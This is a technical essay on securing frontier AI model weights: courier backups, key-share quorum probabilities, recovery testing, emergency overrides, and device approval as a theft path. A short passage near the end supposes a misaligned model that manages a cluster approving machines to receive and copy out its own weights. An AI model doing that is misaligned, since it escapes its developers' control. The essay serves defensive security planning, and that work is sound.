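At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to transfer:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

The draft SL5 standard bans direct network connections between Weight Enclaves, so the developer has to move the model on encrypted physical media. Writing 2 terabytes to a disk at a gigabyte per second takes about half an hour, and reading it at the other end takes the same time. With a five-hour drive, the whole transfer takes about six hours.

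A courier compares better with the network when there is more data to move. An archive of 50 such models comes to 100 terabytes, which would take 22 hours to send over the same network link. A van could carry it in the same five hours, and staff could write and read the disks in parallel.

For a finished model, this delay hardly matters, because the disk can and must leave long before any disaster. The rule is a bigger constraint during training. A checkpoint for resuming training includes the weights and, with one common training method, two running averages and a high-precision copy for each weight. This could bring the total for a trillion-weight model to about 14 terabytes, which would take three and a half years to send out at a cap of 1 megabit per second.

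A developer could send a disk to the second enclave every day. If the first building were destroyed, the developer would lose at most a day of training plus the few hours needed to write the disk. For a run that costs $200 million over 100 days, a lost day costs $2 million, enough to pay for many courier deliveries. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some distributed training might synchronize through daily deliveries of physical media. If that is feasible, a daily backup should be too.

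Shipping disks by courier creates opportunities for theft. Purdue University's *DoD SAFE Outage Guidance*, which covers sensitive government data, calls for encryption and a continuous, documented chain of custody for anything mailed. UpGuard's *MP-5*, a summary of NIST's control on transporting media, adds that only explicitly authorized people may carry the media. Custody records show who had the disk, but not whether that person copied it. The developer should encrypt each shipment under a separate data key and not send that key with the disk in any form. If a disk goes missing, the developer can destroy its key.

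The draft requires staff to hold all external data in a staging area and screen it for malicious content, but screening cannot detect such content in an encrypted backup. A backup returning from ordinary storage would probably need an exception that relies on the developer's signature.

### What takes the longest

Collecting approvals, moving disks and preparing machines can all happen at once, because an encrypted disk can travel before anyone has approved its use. If these steps take times A, D and H, and loading and testing the model takes L, the recovery time is:

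max(A, D, H) + L

Suppose the keyholders need 18 hours to assemble, the disk takes 6 hours to arrive by courier, the standby machines are ready, and loading takes 2 hours. The developer would restore the model in 20 hours. Replacing the courier with the 27-minute network transfer would save no time, because loading would still have to wait for the keyholders.

The keyholders and the courier are of little use if the developer has no standby machines. Six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing its equipment in the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Early in the outage, it also limited how many new virtual machines customers could start in the damaged UAE region, according to status updates republished in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, stressed that computing capacity for AI was already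 scarce in an interview for *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A developer that needed thousands of accelerators at short notice would be competing with everyone else who wanted them.

Hardware for a Weight Enclave takes even longer to put into service. Thiergart and colleagues want organizations to inspect critical components before first use, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. Outside technicians who install the components need a constant escort from the most thoroughly vetted staff. If a developer skipped these steps after a disaster, an attacker would have a good opportunity to supply altered chips.

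Some approvals are outside the developer's control. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that when the first UAE facility caught fire, the fire department cut the power and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. A different arrangement of keyholders would not have shortened that wait, but a standby site would have made it less important.

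### How many keyholders to require

Suppose five people hold shares of the recovery key and any three can use it. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being lost, recovery fails when at least three are lost:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

This is about 0.12%, or one chance in 860. If each share instead has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has the same 0.12% chance of obtaining a quorum, because three shares are enough to form one and losing three is enough to prevent it. Requiring more shares lowers the risk from theft but raises the risk from loss, and requiring fewer does the opposite.

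| Quorum | Chance that recovery fails | Chance that a thief gets a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

A five-of-nine scheme seems best in theory because it reduces both risks, but the developer has to find and vet nine trustworthy people and bring five of them together in an emergency.

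A share can also be safe but out of reach, for example if a war closes the airspace or its holder is in hospital. If each holder has a 20% chance of being unavailable on the first day, a three-of-five quorum has a 5.8% chance of missing a one-day deadline. That is fifty times the risk of losing the key permanently, and may be the more useful figure for a developer with a short recovery time objective.

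All these figures assume that losing one share doesn't make losing another more likely, and the Gulf strikes show how badly that assumption can fail. Suppose three of the five holders keep their shares at headquarters, which has a 1% chance of being destroyed. The chance that recovery fails rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, almost entirely because of the risk to headquarters. With only two shares there, the chance would be about 0.26%, because the other three would usually survive. No building should hold three of the shares, and ideally none should be in the data center they are meant to help replace.

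Several shares can also be stolen at once. If all five holders use the same model of smartcard, one flaw in it could expose every share. Limiting each card model to two shares would require three card models. The holders should also avoid bringing their cards on the same trip or to the same company retreat, since one robbery could then yield enough shares for a quorum.

### Services that depend on each other

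Recovery can also fail because each system needs another one to start first. In the UAE, the one zone that escaped damage kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. The AWS management console, which customers needed to move their data, was impaired. AWS focused on restoring its main storage and database services because many other services relied on them.

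A model developer could easily create a loop of this kind:

1. The accelerators need the data key, which the key service releases after attestation.
2. The key service needs an HSM to unwrap the data key.
3. The HSM's administrators need the company's login system to reach it.
4. The login system runs on servers whose disks are encrypted under a key in the same HSM.

Nobody notices the loop while everything is running, but none of the four components can start after a complete shutdown. The developer can break the loop by keeping one component independent, for example by putting a spare HSM at the standby site with administrator cards that work without the login system. The verifier's reference values, the list of approved processors and the software for loading the model also have to survive the disaster. Printed instructions and telephone numbers help too, because staff can't use a recovery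 manual that was stored in the lost data center.

AI developers have a less familiar version of this problem, because their engineers increasingly rely on the company's own models to write code and operate its systems. A developer should check that its staff can restore a model without the model's help.

### Testing a restore

An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete, unreadable or missing. After the Daejeon fire, Asia Business Daily, citing data from a lawmaker's office, reported that claims of daily backups for more than 60% of systems did not match reality.

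Regular checks also make a quorum much more reliable. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost every year and nobody checks for five years, each share has a 23% chance of being gone by the end, and recovery has an 8% chance of failing. If the holders check every year and replace any missing shares, the total risk of recovery failing over the five years is about 0.6%.

The difficulty with weights is that a full restore creates another usable copy. A thief might even propose a drill in order to get one. The developer can test most of the process without decrypting the model:

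- Staff compare the hash of the encrypted backup with the recorded value. This detects damage and needs no key.
- The keyholders use their real shares to decrypt a short test message. With threshold decryption, this does not rebuild the recovery key.
- The standby site loads a file of random weights in the same format as the model, which tests the disks, the software and the machines' attestation.

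Together, these measures leave one gap, which is that the encrypted file could be intact but contain the wrong model or have the wrong data key. The developer can largely rule this out when making the backup by having the protected machine decrypt the finished file and compare it with the original before deleting the data key.

An occasional full restore is still worthwhile, because parts that work separately may not work together. It is safest to do this in the standby enclave, with the same approvals as a real emergency. Staff can run a fixed set of prompts, compare the answers with those from the original model, and then erase the key. They should also time the exercise, because a plan to recover in one day is not credible if the last drill took four days.

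### Emergency overrides

An override built for emergencies can be exploited at any time. Managers may want one after a disaster, so that a single executive can open the backup or so that the model can be loaded onto rented machines that have not passed attestation. Suppose the developer gives its chief executive a complete copy of the recovery key, with the same 5% chance of theft as any share. The chance of a failed recovery drops from 0.12% to 0.006%, but the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 5.1%, which removes nearly all the protection that the quorum provided against theft.

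A delay is a better substitute for a missing keyholder. The developer could give a sixth share to an HSM at a third site, which would release it only if two holders asked and all five had a week's notice. Any holder could cancel the request. If a disaster killed three holders, the other two could still recover the model after a week. A thief with two stolen cards would have to wait that week while the holders received alerts. The sixth share breaks Entrust's rule that the number of shares should be less than twice the quorum, so the developer has to be confident that nobody can tamper with the HSM or its clock.

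The developer can make many emergency decisions in advance, while nobody is under pressure. It can approve the standby machines, choose the order in which to restore models and decide who may declare a disaster. This also protects against an attacker who damages a data center to provoke a hasty recovery.

### What existing standards require

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has no contingency planning controls of its own. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, and they intend the complete version to build on existing US government baselines. These include FedRAMP High, for cloud services that handle sensitive government data, and Impact Level 6, for classified data in the cloud. Both draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

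CP-9, the catalogue's control on backups, requires an organization to back up its users' data, its system-level information and its system documentation, and to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the backups. NIST lets the organization choose how often to back up each of these, as long as the frequency meets its recovery objectives, so an organization with lenient objectives can comply with infrequent backups.

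NIST's baseline for high-impact systems adds five enhancements. Organizations must test whether their backups are reliable, restore a sample of them as part of contingency tests, encrypt them and send copies to an alternate storage site. They must also keep copies of critical software in a separate facility or a fire-rated container. NIST counts key management systems as critical software, so these separate copies would help prevent the loop described above.

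Two other enhancements are optional. One is a redundant second system that can take over without losing data. The other requires two people to approve deleting a backup, which would make it harder for one insider to destroy a model. That requirement does not cover opening a backup, but the SL5 draft's own rule on dual authorization for weight operations should.

CP-9 was not written with model weights in mind and deals mainly with preserving backups. A developer could comply by storing encrypted disks in a distant vault and still have no machine that is allowed to run the model. Another control, CP-7, addresses this by requiring an alternate processing site with protections equivalent to those at the primary site. For a model in a Weight Enclave, that means a second enclave. *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026) reports that South Korea's government expects to need until 2028 to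 set up disaster recovery for 97 major systems, which, unlike an enclave, do not need shielded racks or specially vetted staff. A second enclave would take years to plan and build, so it belongs among the measures that the first version of the SL5 standard was meant to cover.

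## Is a secret that can move among approved devices still non-exportable?

Every standby site and replacement device adds to the number of machines that may hold a secret, and vendors disagree about whether moving the secret to one of them counts as exporting it. Thales doesn't count cloning a key to another Luna HSM as export, reasoning that the key already existed within the security domain. Microsoft's cloud key service can similarly send a key from an HSM to a TEE that has passed attestation, but only if the key is marked exportable, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* calls the operation "key export".

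### Three answers

On the strict view, a device that can send a secret to another device has an export function, whatever the vendor calls it. The device sends the secret when it receives the right credentials and a destination that passes its checks, whether the command came from the owner, a thief or an employee whom a thief has deceived. The secret's safety therefore depends on the people and code that control the transfer. NIST's guideline on authentication, by Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025), applies this standard to login keys at the highest assurance level. Gekker and colleagues argue for a similar standard for secure weight modules (SWMs), in which hardware must prevent extraction even if an attacker controls all the software, because policy and configuration alone will not stop advanced attackers.

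Under the closed-set view, the test is what a thief could do with the secret. Moving it between equivalent devices does not change this, because every device in the set enforces the same restrictions and nobody can read the secret in any of them. The boundary of a single device is also somewhat arbitrary. An HSM moves keys between its own storage and processor, and a model too large for one accelerator must be spread over several to run. If eight accelerators in one sealed case count as one device, it is hard to explain why the same eight should not count as one when they are split between two sealed cases joined by an encrypted link.

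This argument works only if the devices are equivalent. Moving a key from an HSM to a TEE on a server puts it on hardware whose manufacturer excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so Microsoft has good reason to call that an export.

RAND and the SL5 draft mostly do not address the question. No sealed device can yet run a large model, so their measures restrict how many copies exist, how much data can leave and who has access. This containment approach is meant to prevent theft even if an attacker defeats any one protection. At its third security level, for example, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code they like on the weights but limiting each of them to 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of such accounts, such as 50. If a model took up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, one researcher would need 42 years to send it out, and all 50 together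 would need ten months.

Containment is partly a substitute for HSM-like devices for model weights, which do not exist. RAND considers such devices far more robust than the other approaches it describes, because no group of people could access the weights except through a few predetermined operations.

### How the risk grows with the number of devices

Suppose each of N devices has an independent chance p of yielding the secret to a thief. The thief needs only one, so the total risk is:

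P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a 0.1% chance for each device, the risk rises quickly:

| Devices | Chance that at least one yields the secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If a single device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, a fleet of 1,000 would need devices about a thousand times more secure, each with a one-in-a-million chance, to have the same total risk. This is a strong reason not to treat another approved device as harmless. It matters more for weights than for keys, because a signing key may need only three HSMs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in GPU memory, points out that inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant sites. Inference also uses the same weights for millions of requests, which gives a thief plenty of time.

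However, devices in real fleets are not equally exposed. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are rented and each has a 2% chance of yielding the weights, while the other 990 are in guarded buildings and each has a 0.001% chance. The total risk is 19%, and removing the ten rented devices would reduce it to 1%. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing locations carefully than by shrinking the fleet. Careful placement is easier for models the developer uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the developer, which could take place entirely in guarded facilities.

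Device failures are not independent either. If the 0.1% is the chance that a thief finds a flaw in the shared design, all 1,000 devices fail together or none do, and the total risk is 0.1% instead of 63%. But using fewer devices would not reduce that risk, and once a thief has found the flaw, the developer has no safe device to move the weights to.

The number of devices matters again if the thief needs physical access to exploit the flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a flaw exists and a 1% chance that the thief can reach any given device. With one device, the risk of theft is 0.05%. With 1,000 devices, the thief can almost certainly reach at least one, so the risk is nearly 5%.

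The formula also assumes that each device holds the whole secret. Suppose the developer divides the model equally among eight accelerators and runs 125 of these groups, for 1,000 accelerators. A thief who opens one accelerator gets an eighth of the weights, and opening another with the same eighth adds nothing. The chance of getting any particular eighth is 1 − 0.999¹²⁵, or about 12%, so the chance of getting all eight parts is tiny.

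| What the thief needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, if each holds the data key and the thief has the encrypted weights | 63% |
| Two different eighths, if a quarter of the weights is enough | 24% |
| All eight parts | About one in 27 million |

The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that attacks on each accelerator succeed or fail independently. A thief who knows how to open one accelerator can probably open the other seven in the same group. Dividing the weights still helps against an attack that has to succeed separately on each chip, such as one that destroys many chips for every success. Keeping the data key off the accelerators after the weights have loaded would preserve this benefit, but the accelerators would need the key again at every restart.

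### The authority to add a device

The number of approved devices does not reflect how easily somebody can approve another. A thief with that authority can leave the existing devices alone, add one of their own and have the secret sent to it. If the thief has a chance a of gaining the authority, the total risk becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p)ᴺ

With a = 2% and p = 0.1%, the owner of a single device has a risk of about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the authority.

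On a Luna HSM, whoever holds the domain secret controls where keys can move. In a key-release system, whoever can edit the policy has that control. It is less obvious who has it in PKCS #11, where the security officer decides which wrapping keys to trust. Focardi and Luccio's security proof does not cover cases where the officer issues even one wrong command.

A thief who controls the authority can read the secret if any public key can join, but can only use it if joining is restricted to genuine devices. Use alone is enough to sign malicious updates, but it does limit someone stealing a model. Gekker and colleagues note that a thief with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on relatively few examples. A thief who had loaded the model into an inference-only SWM could not do this and could run the model only on as many modules as they had. RAND's proposed device would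 allow some fine-tuning, so it might not preserve the safeguards.

The closed-set view is therefore more persuasive for weights than for signing keys, as long as a dishonest administrator cannot change what counts as a genuine device. The manufacturer usually decides this, so it holds the authority too. Gekker and colleagues write that key management in TEE systems defaults to the hardware vendor and that SWMs may need a different arrangement. They want developers to decide early who generates, holds and rotates the keys.

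Software can also hold the authority to approve machines. Cloud operators commonly let a program add machines when demand rises, and anyone who can alter that program can add a machine of their own. An AI system that manages the cluster can do so too. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which might try to copy themselves out, as a form of insider threat, although the first version of their draft has no measures specifically for them. A developer should at least prevent a model from approving machines to receive its own weights.

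### Measures that narrow the path

An owner can eliminate the authority to add devices by permanently disabling the function that adds them, but then the set of approved devices can only shrink. Most owners will want to keep the function and restrict it.

| Measure | Attacker it stops | Attacker it misses | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination fixed in advance | Someone who takes over the path later | Someone who controls the approved destination | A site that the owner did not name beforehand cannot receive the secret |
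| Dual authorization | One dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen login | Two people who collude or believe the same lie | The owner has to reach a second person |
| Enforced delay | A thief who has to finish before anyone notices | A thief whose request looks routine | Recovery has to wait even if everyone agrees |
| Limited number of copies | A thief who wants many copies | A thief who finds one unused copy in the allowance | The owner may run out |
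| Tamper-evident logs | An insider who fears discovery | A thief who needs to succeed only once | Little, unless copying stops when the log fails |

In Azure, the owner sets the release policy when creating an exportable key, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*. The command reference *az keyvault key* includes an option to make the policy immutable, but an immutable policy can still allow new destinations if its conditions are broad. One of Microsoft's examples checks who signed the program that requests the key. If a policy checked nothing else about the program, anyone who obtained the signer's private key could write a new program that qualified.

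The owner can avoid this by naming the exact measurement of one program, but then the program could not receive the key after its next update. To keep using the weights after any update, including an emergency patch, the owner would have to decrypt them with the old program and encrypt them again under a new key.

Dual authorization protects against a lone insider, but the same convincing request to add a server may deceive both approvers. RAND explains that a foreign agent can hide their identity and aims, and can often persuade an employee that a harmful action is legitimate. The approvers should therefore check the server's identity separately, for example by having one of them contact the site directly.

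In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, but rotation also gives a thief more people to target. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible. For physical access at its fourth security level, RAND does not consider two people enough and wants further approval or validation before any pair can reach the machines.

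At the same level, RAND requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. Dual authorization alone would not stop that attacker, who could supply both approvals. The same delay would work well for changes to the list of approved devices. But RAND describes the delay as a software limitation, so an intruder who controlled the review system might be able to skip it.

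A delay can also leave a known security hole open while the fix waits for approval. The developer can reduce this risk by delaying only changes that give access and letting staff remove a device or shut down a path immediately. A developer that loses a site would still have to wait to add machines, unless it had already approved them.

**Copy limits.** RAND wants developers to approve the number of full copies in advance. A limit works best if it allows only as many key releases as are needed. Suppose the developer authorizes 12 releases of the data key for 12 new machines. If a thief uses one, the last machine will not receive the key, and staff will have a reason to investigate. If the developer authorizes 15 in case of emergencies, a thief can use one of the spares without causing a failure. The developer should therefore require separate approval for the spares. The limit also has to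 apply to key releases after restarts, or a thief could disguise a new machine as an old one that needs the key again.

RAND suggests sending logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network so that intruders can't edit them. Microsoft advises customers to set alerts for unexpected backup and restore operations so that they can detect key theft early. Nobody can revoke stolen weights, so for weights such an alert comes too late. The log should therefore record any request to add a device, and the request should take effect only after a delay, so that somebody has time to cancel it.

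Combining the measures helps only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. RAND calls for two independent layers of protection at its third security level, four at its fourth and eight at its fifth, with each layer expected to hold even if all the others fail. If one administrator account controls the approvals, the clock and the log, a thief who takes over that account defeats all of them. RAND also recommends testing the isolation with software that sits beside the weights and repeatedly tries to copy itself out. An owner could test its approval process by regularly trying to add a device that should be rejected.

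### Where the views still differ

If a secret is non-exportable when it never exists in usable form outside a stated set of approved devices, then cloning a key to another Luna HSM in the same domain would not be an export. Releasing it to a TEE would not be one either, if the owner had put that TEE in the set.

A supporter of the closed-set view can truthfully say that the key exists only in approved devices. A supporter of the strict view would reply that the hardware guarantees this only until somebody with the authority approves the wrong device. The owner can make the claim more informative by stating who has that authority, for example by saying that the key exists only in genuine Luna HSMs approved by three of five named officers. A buyer could then judge the officers as well as the hardware.

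The containment view and the closed-set view disagree about how much risk an extra device adds. If each device is almost perfectly secure, another one adds little risk, and the developer should probably spend its money on better hardware. If the devices may have undiscovered flaws, the developer should keep their number down and restrict what leaves the building, even if every device is sealed. For now, the containment view is the more practical guide for weights, because no complete SWM exists.

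Whether to permit copying at all depends on how the cost of theft compares with the cost of loss. Suppose a backup path would reduce the chance of losing a model from 2% to 0.1% but raise the chance of theft from 1% to 1.5%. If L is the cost of losing the model and T is the cost of its theft, the path is worthwhile when:

0.019 × L > 0.005 × T

The developer should therefore accept the path if theft would do less than 3.8 times as much harm as loss. The harm from theft of an ordinary commercial model may well fall below that threshold, because the developer can still sell access to a model that somebody has copied. For a model that could help build biological weapons, theft might do thousands of times more harm than loss, and the strict view's ban on copying would make sense.

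People outside the company would bear much of that harm, while the developer would bear most of the harm from losing the model. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to permit more copying than the public would want.
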